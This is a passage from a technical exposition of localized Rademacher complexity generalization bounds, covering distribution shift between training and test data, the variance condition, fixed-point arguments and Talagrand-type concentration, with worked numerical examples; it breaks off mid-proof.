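# Localized Rademacher complexity bounds when training and test distributions differ

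## Training on one distribution and testing on another

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than the best predictor available to the learning algorithm. The limit depends on how much training data there is and how flexible the set of predictors is. Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of that flexibility. Its local version measures the flexibility of only the predictors close to the best one, which often gives a much smaller bound. Most of these theorems assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, but localized bounds under distribution shift drop that assumption.

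The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution fails in ordinary use. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a person's company mailbox and then used on their home computer. Nearly all of its training mail was professional, so it may mark private messages from unfamiliar addresses as spam.

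### Risk, excess risk and the density ratio

An example z = (x, y) consists of an input x and a label y. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of predictors from which the algorithm chooses, such as all linear functions of ten features. A *loss* ℓ(h, z) measures how badly hypothesis h does on example z; in regression it is usually the squared error (h(x) − y)². The *risk* of h is its expected loss. Let P be the distribution that produces the training examples and Q the distribution on which the predictor will have to perform. Each hypothesis then has two risks:

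R_P(h) = E_P[ℓ(h, z)] and R_Q(h) = E_Q[ℓ(h, z)].

The learner knows neither distribution. It has n independent examples z₁, …, zₙ from P and can compute the *empirical risk* of a hypothesis h, which is its average loss on those examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, zᵢ). *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) selects the hypothesis ĥ with the smallest empirical risk.

The best hypothesis in H is h_P under P and h_Q under Q. The *excess risk* of h is R_P(h) − R_P(h_P) under P and R_Q(h) − R_Q(h_Q) under Q. This is narrower than the total error of a trained model. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes an approximation error, which arises when even the best hypothesis in the class falls short of the best possible predictor, and an optimization error, which arises when training stops short of the empirical minimum. Excess risk relative to h_P leaves out the approximation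 error, and exact ERM has no optimization error.

The *density ratio* w = dQ/dP gives how many times as likely each example is under Q as under P. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) starts from the identity E_P[w·f] = E_Q[f], which holds for any bounded function f. Taking f to be the loss expresses the test risk as a weighted average over the training distribution: R_Q(h) = E_P[w(z) ℓ(h, z)]. W is an upper bound on w. If W = 10, no example is more than ten times as likely in testing as in training.

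Requiring W to be finite is restrictive. Where Q produces examples that P never produces, the ratio is infinite, and Adil and Błasiok point out that even knowing both densities exactly would not help, because the training data carry no information about the labels there. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that came close to this while developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but those differences would not help it identify a 70-year-old man as healthy.

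### Three ways for the distributions to differ

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input does not, so the density ratio depends only on the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

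Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector whose training X-rays show the disease in 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. Suppose 5% is also the true rate. Then w is 50 for every patient with pneumonia and about 0.95 for everyone else, whatever their X-rays show. The best prediction for a given X-ray also changes. If a finding is 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, a patient with that finding has a 9% chance of pneumonia under the old rate and an 84% chance under the new one.

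The labelling rule itself can also change, which is called *concept shift*. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, which vary by region. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays, once labelled bacterial pneumonia, might after 2020 be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same categories for shifts that affect large pretrained models.

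A learner with no labels from Q needs some assumption of this kind. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of classifying cats and dogs. Suppose the images stay the same but every label flips. A learner who sees only unlabelled test images cannot tell this case from one in which nothing changed, and any predictor that does well in one does badly in the other.

### Why more training data may not be enough

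Under covariate shift, a larger training sample may not reduce the test error, even when W is modest. Suppose inputs are of two types, A and B, and the label is always 0 for A and always 1 for B. Type B makes up 5% of inputs under P and half under Q. The density ratio is then 10 on type B and about 0.53 on type A, so W = 10. If the hypothesis class contains only constant predictions and the loss is squared, ERM predicts the average training label, which approaches 0.05 as n grows. That prediction has a risk of about 0.45 under Q, whereas the best constant, 0.5, has a risk of 0.25. As n grows, the excess risk under P goes to zero, but the excess risk under Q stays near 0.20.

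A class that allowed a separate prediction for each type would not have this problem, because it would be *well-specified*, meaning that it contains the true rule, and the same hypothesis would be best under both distributions. In general, bounding the test error takes two steps. The first is to bound how fast the excess risk under P falls as n grows. This is the classical problem, and its standard solution does not involve Q. The second is to determine what a small excess risk under P implies under Q. This requires some link between the distributions, such as a bound on w or on the discrepancy, the largest gap between P and Q in how much two hypotheses of the class disagree.

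### Global Rademacher complexity and uniform convergence

Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The *global Rademacher complexity* of a class F of functions is

Rad_n(F) = E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ),

where the expectation runs over both the sample and the signs. The signs act as meaningless labels, and the supremum picks the function that happens to match them best. A single fixed function has complexity zero, because on average it does not match random signs at all. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity one. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

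The argument from complexity to excess risk has three steps. It is convenient to work with the excess loss g_h(z) = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h_P, z), whose mean under P is exactly the excess risk of h. Since ĥ minimizes the empirical risk, its average loss on the sample is no larger than that of h_P, and so the sample average of g_ĥ is at most zero. Subtracting a non-positive number can only increase the right-hand side, which gives

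R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h_P) ≤ sup_{h∈H} { E_P[g_h] − (1/n) Σ g_h(zᵢ) }.

The supremum is there because ĥ depends on the sample. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, the average over the sample is close to the mean by the law of large numbers. But ERM selects a hypothesis with a low sample average, which may be low by chance. A bound that holds for all hypotheses at once (*uniform convergence*) covers whichever one ERM selects.

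The second step, *symmetrization*, uses a "ghost" sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ drawn from P independently of the first sample. Replacing the mean E_P[g_h] with the average over the ghost sample can only increase the expected supremum. This leaves a sum of differences g_h(z′ᵢ) − g_h(zᵢ). The two examples in each pair have the same distribution, so multiplying each difference by a random sign does not change the expected supremum. Splitting the sum in two then bounds the expected supremum by 2 Rad_n(G), where G is the set of all excess losses g_h. The loss of h_P does not affect the complexity because it is common to every member of G and its product with random signs averages to zero.

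So far the bound holds only on average over samples. The third step uses the *bounded-differences inequality*, also known as McDiarmid's inequality: a function of n independent examples stays close to its mean if no single example can change it much. If the loss lies between 0 and b, replacing one example moves the supremum by at most 2b/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h_P) ≤ 2 Rad_n(G) + b √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

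*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) verifies symmetrization and the bounded-differences step in the proof assistant Lean, for the version of the supremum that takes absolute values.

### The rate for a bounded linear class

Take linear predictors h(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ on d features, with labels and predictions between −1 and 1. A change of coordinates gives every feature a mean square of 1 under P and makes the average product of any two different features zero. In these coordinates E_P[h(x)²] = ‖θ‖², and since no prediction exceeds 1 in size, θ has length at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best match with the random signs is then at most the length of the vector (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ. When one squares this length and averages over the signs, the products of different examples cancel and leave E‖x‖²/n = d/n. Hence

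Rad_n(H) ≤ √(d/n).

Sonoda and colleagues formalize the same calculation for inputs and weight vectors of limited length. Their bound is the product of the two length limits divided by √n, so it depends on the dimension d only if the lengths grow with d.

The risk bound uses the complexity of the excess losses, whereas √(d/n) describes the complexity of the predictions. Talagrand's contraction principle, which Jiao and colleagues include among their tools, relates the two. If changing a prediction changes the loss by at most L times as much, the complexity of the excess losses is at most L times that of the predictions. For squared loss with labels and predictions between −1 and 1, L is 4.

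For some classes of this kind, the complexity is actually of order √(d/n). Suppose the d features record which of d equally common groups an example belongs to, and the predictor can assign each group any value between −1 and 1. Each group contributes the absolute value of a sum of about n/d random signs. When the groups are large, adding these contributions and dividing by n gives about 0.8 √(d/n).

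The running example for comparing the later bounds is bounded linear regression with d = 10 features, n = 100,000 training examples and a density ratio of at most W = 10. Without shift, the bound does not depend on W and is of order √(10/100,000) = 0.01. With the constants above (L = 4, b = 4) and 95% confidence, the guaranteed excess risk is about 0.11, so 0.01 indicates only the order of the bound. Learning theorists call a bound that shrinks like 1/√n a *slow rate*. Reducing 0.01 to 0.001 would take ten million examples.

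### Where the argument is wasteful

A class of two predictors shows how the bound can depend on a predictor that ERM will almost never choose. Suppose one predictor always answers 1, the other always answers −1, and each label is 1 with probability 90%. The Rademacher complexity of this class is about 0.8/√n, because one of the two predictors always matches at least half of the random signs. With 100 examples, that is 0.08. But ERM chooses the wrong predictor only if at least half of the 100 labels are −1, which has probability below one in ten trillion.

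Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, identify a shortcoming of global averages, which measure the complexity of the whole class even though the algorithm is likely to pick a function with small error and so uses only a small part of it. As a result, they write, the best rate that global averages can give is of order 1/√n. The loss occurs in the first step, where a supremum over all of H replaces the single hypothesis ĥ. A sharper proof of the second step, symmetrization, would gain little because, as *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) recalls, Rademacher complexity controls uniform convergence from below as well as from above.

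In the running example, ERM could choose a fixed hypothesis with excess risk 0.5 over h_P only if that hypothesis's average loss on the 100,000 examples were no larger than that of h_P. By Hoeffding's inequality, the bounded-differences inequality for a plain average, the probability of this is below e⁻⁷⁰⁰. The uniform bound already shows, with 95% confidence, that ĥ has excess risk below about 0.11, but the supremum used to derive that bound is taken over the entire class.

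The third step has the same weakness. Jiao and colleagues observe that McDiarmid's inequality uses only the largest possible size of the excess loss, not its variance, which may be smaller when the excess risk is smaller. For squared loss in the running example, the excess loss g_h satisfies |g_h| ≤ 4|h − h_P|, so its variance is at most 16 times the mean squared distance between h and h_P. The excess loss therefore varies little for hypotheses near h_P, and ERM chooses among these hypotheses. Local Rademacher complexity restricts the supremum to them, which in favourable cases lowers the order of the bound from √(d/n) to d/n, or 0.0001 in the running example.

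## Measuring capacity only near the best hypothesis

Local Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of one part of a class. For a class F of functions and a radius r, it is

Rad_n({f ∈ F : T(f) ≤ r}),

where T(f) is an upper bound on the variance of f, usually its mean square E_P[f²]. In the analysis of ERM, the functions are the excess losses g_h. A small T then means that h has nearly the same losses as the best hypothesis h_P, and only such hypotheses count towards the complexity. For now, training and test data both come from P.

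### Choosing the radius

A small ball around h_P has low complexity, but the resulting bound is useful only if the ball contains ĥ. Choosing r therefore seems to require knowing how close ĥ is to h_P, which is what the argument aims to show. Ohn and Kim's tutorial on localization, *Toward fast rates*, explains how to avoid this circularity by starting with the whole class and shrinking the ball in steps.

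In the running example, let θ_P be the weight vector of h_P. In the coordinates used earlier, where E_P[h(x)²] = ‖θ‖², the linear predictors within a mean squared distance r of h_P are those with ‖θ − θ_P‖² ≤ r. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that gave a bound of √(d/n) for the whole class now bounds the local complexity by √(dr/n), because θ − θ_P has length at most √r.

For squared loss on this class, the mean squared distance between h and h_P is at most the excess risk of h (proved below). Any bound on the excess risk of ĥ is therefore also a radius within which ĥ must lie. The steps below ignore constants. Over the whole class, r = 1 and the bound is the global 0.01, so ĥ lies within radius 0.01. Over that smaller ball, the bound is √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, so ĥ lies within radius 0.001. The next steps give 0.00032, 0.00018 and 0.00013. The sequence approaches the *fixed point* r* = d/n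 = 0.0001, the radius at which √(dr/n) equals r. Bartlett and colleagues show that each step reduces the ratio of the current radius to r* to at most its square root, so seven steps from r = 1 end within 8% of r*.

The argument cannot shrink the radius below r*, because in a smaller ball the bound on the random fluctuations is larger than the radius and no longer rules out that ERM chose a hypothesis outside the ball. A ball with a radius well above r* contains ĥ, but it also contains hypotheses that another step would exclude, and these make the bound larger than necessary. Each step holds only with high probability, but Ohn and Kim halve the radius at each step, so the number of steps grows only like log n and the total probability of failure stays small.

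The result has the right order, since ordinary least squares has an average excess risk of about σ²d/n when the labels are a linear function plus noise of variance σ².

### Sub-root functions and the star-hull

The exact local complexity of most classes is unknown, so we use an upper bound ψ(r). To ensure that ψ has a well-defined fixed point, we choose it to be *sub-root*, meaning that ψ is non-negative and nondecreasing and ψ(r)/√r is nonincreasing. Such a function grows no faster than a square root. The bound √(dr/n) is the borderline case because its ratio to √r is constant.

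A sub-root function ψ has exactly one positive fixed point unless it is zero everywhere. Since ψ(r)/√r never increases, ψ(r)/r is strictly decreasing and equals 1 at a single radius r*. ψ(r) is larger than r below r* and smaller than r above it. Sums and minima of sub-root functions are also sub-root. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) relies on this for problems in which a fixed set of examples is split at random into a labelled training part and an unlabelled test part. It sums the sub-root functions for the two parts and works with the fixed point of the sum.

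The local complexity of an arbitrary class may fail to be sub-root. If a class consists of the zero function and one function far from it, the complexity is zero for small r and jumps when the ball reaches the second function. The *star-hull* of a class around zero removes such jumps by adding every scaled-down copy of every function:

star(F, 0) = {αf : f ∈ F, 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}.

Let T(f) = E_P[f²], and suppose f is the function in the star-hull that best matches the random signs among those with T(f) ≤ r₂. For a smaller radius r₁, the star-hull also contains √(r₁/r₂)·f, whose mean square is at most r₁ and whose match with the signs is √(r₁/r₂) times that of f. The complexity at r₁ is therefore at least √(r₁/r₂) times the complexity at r₂, which is the sub-root property. Using the star-hull enlarges the class, but usually only slightly, because approximating every function in F and every scaling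 factor α between 0 and 1 is enough to approximate every function in the star-hull.

### The localized bound

The central result of Bartlett and colleagues is their Theorem 3.3. Its assumptions are that all functions in F take values in an interval [a, b] and that, for some constant B and every f in F,

Var[f] ≤ T(f) ≤ B·E_P[f].

Let ψ be a sub-root function with fixed point r* that satisfies ψ(r) ≥ B·Rad_n({f ∈ F : T(f) ≤ r}) for every r ≥ r*. Then for any K > 1 and x > 0, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, every f in F satisfies

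E_P[f] ≤ K/(K − 1) · (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) + c₁K r*/B + x(11(b − a) + c₂BK)/n,

with c₁ = 704 and c₂ = 26. The constants fall to c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 5 if ψ bounds the local complexity of the star-hull instead of that of F, and if scaling a function by α scales T by at most α². The theorem also has a matching inequality in the other direction, from the true mean to the sample average. The number x sets the confidence, and x = 3 corresponds to 95%.

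The localized bound replaces the complexity of the whole class in the uniform bound with r*, but it also multiplies the sample average by K/(K − 1), which is larger than 1. For ERM this factor does not loosen the bound, because the sample average of the excess loss of ĥ is at most zero, and multiplying it by a positive factor keeps it so.

To apply the theorem to excess losses, take L as in the contraction principle and suppose that for some constant B₀ every hypothesis satisfies

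E_P[(h − h_P)²] ≤ B₀ (R_P(h) − R_P(h_P)).

Take T(g_h) = L²E_P[(h − h_P)²]. The excess loss is at most L|h − h_P| in size, so its variance is at most T(g_h), and T(g_h) is at most B₀L² times the excess risk. The theorem therefore applies with B = B₀L². Contraction adds one more factor of L, so it is enough that

ψ(r) ≥ B₀L³ · Rad_n({h ∈ H : L²E_P[(h − h_P)²] ≤ r}).

Dropping the sample average and taking K = 705/704 gives, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ,

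R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h_P) ≤ 705 r*/B + x(11(b − a) + 27B)/n,

where b − a is now the range of the excess losses. In the printed version of this result, Corollary 5.3, Bartlett and colleagues have B₀L where this derivation gives B₀L³, and they divide r* by B₀ where it gives B₀L². The difference affects only the constants.

The running example has B₀ = 1 and L = 4, so B = 16. The complexity bound is ψ(r) = 16√(dr/n), with fixed point 256d/n, and the main term of the risk bound is 705 × 16 × d/n. Ignoring the factor of 705 × 16, this term is d/n = 0.0001 at n = 100,000, compared with 0.01 for the global bound. A bound of order 0.001 requires 10,000 examples at the localized rate and ten million at the global rate. However, the omitted factor is about 11,000, and including it makes the localized bound weaker than the global one at n = 100,000.

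Bartlett and colleagues attribute the constant 705 to their proof, which uses the first part of the theorem because the class of excess losses is not star-shaped. The second part would have given a constant of 7. They also prove a version in which the learner can compute the complexity term from the sample.

### The variance condition

The assumption that does most of the work is the *variance condition*, also known as the Bernstein condition:

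Var[g_h] ≤ B (R_P(h) − R_P(h_P)) for every h in H.

It means that a hypothesis only slightly worse than h_P also has losses close to those of h_P. Comparing the two on a sample is then easy because the comparison has little noise.

The earlier class of two constant predictors, 1 and −1, shows how the condition can fail. Suppose each label is now 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and the loss counts mistakes. The wrong predictor has an excess risk of only 2ε, but on every example one predictor is right and the other wrong, so the excess loss is always +1 or −1 and has variance close to 1. The constant B must then be about 1/(2ε), which grows without bound as ε shrinks. ERM does learn at the slow rate in this case, even though the class has only two members. If 2ε = 1/√n, ERM picks the wrong predictor about one time in six, and its excess risk is then 1/√n, or about 0.003 with 100,000 examples.

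**Squared loss.** For squared loss, the condition holds whenever the class is bounded and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Expanding the square gives

R_P(h) − R_P(h_P) = E_P[(h − h_P)²] + 2E_P[(h − h_P)(h_P − y)].

Suppose the last term were negative. Moving a small fraction t of the way from h_P to h would change the risk by t times that term plus t²E_P[(h − h_P)²], which is negative for small enough t. The class is convex, so it would contain this new predictor, whose risk is lower than that of h_P. This is impossible because h_P has the lowest risk in the class. The last term is therefore at least zero, so the mean squared distance is at most the excess risk, which is the condition with B₀ = 1. This holds however noisy the labels are within their bounds, even if the true regression function is outside the class.

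Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, so this proof does not cover them, but a weaker condition can be enough. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (2026) studies flow matching, which trains a generative model by regression on the velocities that carry noise to data. In this setting, the mean squared distance from the best network is at most twice the excess risk plus four times an approximation error. The approximation error stays in the analysis, so the fast rate is useful only down to the level of that error.

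**Classification with little label noise.** When the loss counts mistakes, whether the condition holds depends on the labels. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1 given the input x, and suppose the class contains the *Bayes classifier*, which always predicts the more likely label. The excess loss of h is zero wherever h agrees with the Bayes classifier, so its variance is at most the probability that they disagree. Disagreeing at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the risk at x, which is close to 1 where the label is nearly certain and close to 0 where the two labels are about equally likely.

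Massart's noise condition requires that disagreeing with the best hypothesis raise the expected loss by at least m at every input. The probability of disagreement is then at most the excess risk divided by m, so the variance condition holds with B = 1/m. For example, if a random 10% of labels are wrong, m = 0.8 and B = 1.25.

In many problems η passes continuously through 1/2, so some inputs have a cost close to zero. Tsybakov's margin condition allows for this, provided such inputs are rare: the probability that |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t must be at most a constant times t^q for some q > 0. The probability of disagreement is then at most a constant times t^q, for the ambiguous inputs, plus the excess risk divided by t, for the rest. Choosing the best t gives a power version of the variance condition,

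Var[g_h] ≤ C (R_P(h) − R_P(h_P))^β, with β = q/(1 + q).

The *noise exponent* β lies between 0 and 1, and the linear condition is the case β = 1. If a hypothesis has excess risk ε, the standard deviation of its excess loss is of order ε^(β/2), so its sample average fluctuates by about ε^(β/2)/√n. ERM can select it instead of h_P only if this fluctuation is at least as large as ε. Solving for ε gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)), which Ohn and Kim derive in full. If the inputs are spread evenly around the point where η crosses 1/2 in a straight line, then q = 1, β = 1/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3). With 100,000 examples and constants ignored, this rate is about 0.0005, compared with 0.003 for β = 0 and 0.00001 for β = 1.

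### When the variance condition fails

Localization still gives something without any condition on the excess losses. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most the loss itself, so the variance of the loss is at most its mean. Theorem 3.3 therefore applies with B = 1 to the losses ℓ(h, z) instead of the excess losses. Let L* be the best achievable risk, R_P(h_P). Theorem 5.2 of Bartlett and colleagues then bounds the excess risk of ERM by

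c(√(L*r*) + r*),

where c is a constant and r* is now the fixed point for the losses, localized around zero.

The square root comes from the factor K/(K − 1), which mattered little when the sample average was at most zero. Here the sample average is close to L*, so the factor adds about L*/K to the bound, while the complexity term is of order Kr*. The two terms are roughly equal when K is about √(L*/r*), and each is then about √(L*r*).

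The bound is of order r* (the fast rate) when some hypothesis is nearly perfect and √r* (the slow rate) when none is. With r* = 0.0001, a best risk L* of 0.1 gives about 0.003, and a best risk of zero gives 0.0001. Bartlett and colleagues note that the slow rate is the best possible for L* > 0 without further assumptions about the distribution or the class.

### Classes with finite VC dimension

The *VC dimension* of a class of functions with values 0 and 1 is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. For such a class with VC dimension d, Bartlett and colleagues show in Corollary 3.7 that with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ every f satisfies

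E_P[f] ≤ K/(K − 1) · (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) + cK (d log(n/d)/n + x/n).

When f records a classifier's mistakes, the left side is its error rate and the sample average is its training error. So a classifier with no training errors has an error rate of order d log(n/d)/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, this is about 0.0009, nine times the d/n for linear regression.

The logarithm comes from using covering numbers to measure the class. A *covering number* is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within ε. For a VC class, it grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to d. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard bound on Rademacher complexity, integrates the square root of the logarithm of the covering number over all scales ε up to √r. The resulting bound is of order √(dr log(1/r)/n), and its fixed point is larger than d/n by a factor of log(n/d).

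### Origins of the method

Statisticians knew before 2000 that a fixed point determines the rate at which estimators such as ERM converge. Van de Geer and others had proved such results, but in terms of entropy, which may be of no use when the distribution is unknown. Koltchinskii and Panchenko introduced an iterative method that uses local Rademacher averages computed from the data. Their result required the class to contain a function with zero risk. They later removed this requirement with Bousquet, but still measured complexity around the zero function, so the fixed point does not shrink to zero when the best risk is positive.

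Massart solved that problem by working with the differences between each function's loss and the best function's, and introduced the variance condition for these differences. His bounds depended on prior knowledge of the class. Mendelson gave a similar analysis for labels without noise and introduced the star-hull. Bartlett and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2005, and Koltchinskii published a general treatment in 2006. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026) applies Theorem 3.3 to regression with shallow neural networks that have far more parameters than they need to fit the data.

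### Uniform localized convergence

A fixed point compresses the whole function ψ into one number. Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, show that this can lose information, and they replace Theorem 3.3 with a simpler statement that keeps ψ. Suppose that for each fixed radius r, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P[f] − (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) ≤ ψ(r; δ) for all f with T(f) ≤ r.

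Let R be the largest value of T and r₀ any small positive radius. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f either has T(f) ≤ r₀ or satisfies

E_P[f] − (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) ≤ ψ(2T(f); δ/log₂(2R/r₀)).

The proof applies the assumption at the radii r₀, 2r₀, 4r₀, … up to R and splits the failure probability δ among them. Any f with T(f) > r₀ lies in a ball with one of these radii that is at most 2T(f), and since ψ is nondecreasing, ψ(2T(f)) bounds the deviation of f. The number of radii is about log n and enters the bound through its logarithm, so the resulting increase is of order log log n. The statement requires neither the variance condition nor a sub-root ψ.

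The older theorem, with the best choice of K, bounds the same deviation by a multiple of √(r*E_P[f]/B). *Towards Problem-dependent Optimal Learning Rates*, the shorter conference version by Xu and Zeevi, derives this bound from the new one in two steps. The first step uses the variance condition to replace T(f) by B·E_P[f]. The second uses the sub-root property to replace ψ at that radius by its value at r*, multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the two radii. The second step loses nothing if ψ is proportional to √r, as in the running example, but the loss can be large if ψ grows more slowly, as it does for richer classes.

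For Lipschitz functions of one variable, whose slope has a fixed upper limit, the logarithm of the covering number is of order 1/ε, so ψ(r) is of order √(√r/n) and r* is n^(−2/3). Under the variance condition, the excess risk is of order r*, or 0.0005 for n = 100,000, and the two approaches agree. Without that condition, if the loss is at most 1 and L* = 0.1, the older bound √(L*r*) is about 0.007, which is larger than the global bound of order 1/√n, or 0.003. The gap also widens with more data, because for a fixed L* the older bound shrinks only like n^(−1/3). Xu and Zeevi's bound for ERM is of order ψ(L*), or about 0.002. It also replaces L* with a smaller quantity, the *effective loss*, which counts only how much the best hypothesis's loss on each example exceeds the lowest loss that any hypothesis in the class achieves on that example.

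An even better bound would depend on the variance V* of the best hypothesis's loss, which can be small when its average loss is large. ERM cannot achieve this in general. Xu and Zeevi cite a problem in which V* is zero and the best possible rate is at most of order log n/n, yet ERM converges more slowly than 1/√n. They instead split the data in two and use ERM on one half to estimate the best achievable risk. On the other half, they minimize the average loss plus a penalty, which is ψ evaluated at a multiple of the average squared gap between the hypothesis's losses and that estimate. If losses have a fixed upper limit, the excess risk is then of order ψ(V*) or r*, whichever is larger. For VC classes, this replaces the log n factor in earlier variance-dependent bounds with log(1/V*), which is an improvement when V* is not too small.

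Dropping the sub-root requirement also helps under the variance condition. In regression, ψ often has the form √(ar) + cr, where a reflects the noise at the best hypothesis and c is small for large n. Because cr grows faster than a square root, applying the older theorem requires replacing it with a larger term, which usually brings in the worst-case Lipschitz constant of the loss. In the new framework, cr cancels in the fixed-point equation and only a remains. For the running example, this could replace the worst-case factor L = 4 with a quantity that depends on the actual noise. Xu and Zeevi published the journal version of this work in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025.

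In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) take the idea further by giving each hypothesis its own complexity. They fix a probability distribution π over the class before seeing the data. The complexity of a hypothesis at scale ε is log(1/p), where p is the probability that π assigns to the hypotheses within distance ε of it. A hypothesis is therefore simple if π puts a lot of probability near it, even when the rest of the class is rich. The gap between its test and training loss is at most of order ε + √(log(1/p)/n), plus a small confidence term.

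For fully connected networks, this complexity depends on how many directions the learned features of each layer use. In Li and Xu's experiments, larger networks often used fewer directions, so the bound fell as the networks grew. Their proof needs no special conditions if the complexity may depend on the unknown distribution as well as the sample. Computing the bound from the training data alone requires a further condition on the features, and it is an open problem when that condition holds. The bound still has the form of a square root divided by √n, so it improves on a global bound through a smaller complexity, not a faster rate in n.

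## The concentration inequalities behind the localized bound

Rademacher complexity bounds the expected value of the largest gap between true means and sample averages. A bound for a single sample also requires a *concentration inequality*, which limits, with high probability, how far the gap on that sample can exceed its expected value. For a fast rate, this excess must be of order 1/n for hypotheses near h_P.

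### From bounded differences to Talagrand's inequality

The bounded-differences inequality can be far too loose because it ignores the variance. For example, suppose a single function equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 elsewhere. In a sample of 100,000, about 10 examples fall on those inputs, give or take 3, so the sample average is usually within 0.00003 of the mean. At 95% confidence, the bounded-differences inequality bounds the deviation by 0.004, the same as for a function that equals 1 half the time. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, bounds it by 0.00009.

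In *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes*, Yang, Sun and Roy (2019) identify the √(log(1/δ)/n) term from the bounded-differences step as an obstacle to fast rates in bounds over a whole class. The term remains no matter how small the complexity is.

Talagrand's inequality extends Bernstein's from one function to the supremum over a class. Let V be the largest value of E_P[f] − (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) over a class F whose functions take values in [a, b] and have variance at most r. In Bousquet's version, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ,

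V ≤ E[V] + √(2x(r + 2(b − a)E[V])/n) + (b − a)x/(3n).

For a class with one function, E[V] is zero and this is Bernstein's inequality with its usual constants. Theorem 2.1 of Bartlett and colleagues follows in two steps. The square root splits into √(2rx/n) and a part that is at most αE[V] + (b − a)x/(αn) for any α > 0. Symmetrization then bounds E[V] by 2 Rad_n(F), so that

V ≤ 2(1 + α) Rad_n(F) + √(2rx/n) + (b − a)(1/3 + 1/α)x/n.

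The leading deviation term is √(2rx/n), which is of order x/n when r is. In the running example, hypotheses with excess risk up to 0.0001 have excess losses with variance at most 0.0016. At 95% confidence, this makes the leading term 0.0003, compared with 0.03 for the bounded-differences term.

Talagrand's original inequality had unspecified constants. Adamczak (2007), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, credits Massart with the first explicit ones. Massart's variance term is twice Bousquet's. With α = 0.1, his range term is about 320 times (b − a)x/n, compared with about 10 times in Theorem 2.1. Klein and Rio (2005), in *Concentration around the mean for maxima of empirical processes*, extended the sharp form to examples that are independent but not identically distributed, such as a sample drawn partly from P and partly from Q.

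### Rescaling and peeling

Applying Theorem 2.1 to the whole class gives no improvement, because the largest variance is a constant. The proof of Theorem 3.3, the localized bound, therefore scales down the functions with large variance, applies Theorem 2.1 to the rescaled class, and then reverses the scaling.

For a fixed radius r ≥ r*, shell 0 contains the functions with T(f) ≤ r, and shell k contains those with T(f) between 4ᵏ⁻¹r and 4ᵏr. Dividing every function in shell k by 4ᵏ divides its variance by 16ᵏ, which leaves at most r/4ᵏ. All the rescaled functions therefore have variance at most r, so Theorem 2.1 applies to them.

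The next step, *peeling*, bounds the complexity of the rescaled class one shell at a time. Before rescaling, shell k has complexity at most ψ(4ᵏr)/B, which is at most 2ᵏψ(r)/B because ψ is sub-root. Rescaling divides this by 4ᵏ, so the shell contributes at most ψ(r)/(2ᵏB), and all shells together contribute at most 2ψ(r)/B. Bartlett and colleagues use a cruder factor for the outer shells and get 5ψ(r)/B. If ψ grew in proportion to r, every shell would contribute equally and the sum would grow with the number of shells.

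Because r ≥ r*, the sub-root property also gives ψ(r) ≤ √(r·r*). With V now the largest gap over the rescaled class, Theorem 2.1 becomes

V ≤ 10(1 + α)√(r·r*)/B + √(2rx/n) + (b − a)(1/3 + 1/α)x/n.

The right-hand side grows only like √r, so it equals r/(4BK) at some radius. The proof uses that radius.

It remains to undo the rescaling. For a function f in shell k ≥ 1, multiplying by 4ᵏ gives

E_P[f] ≤ (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) + 4ᵏV.

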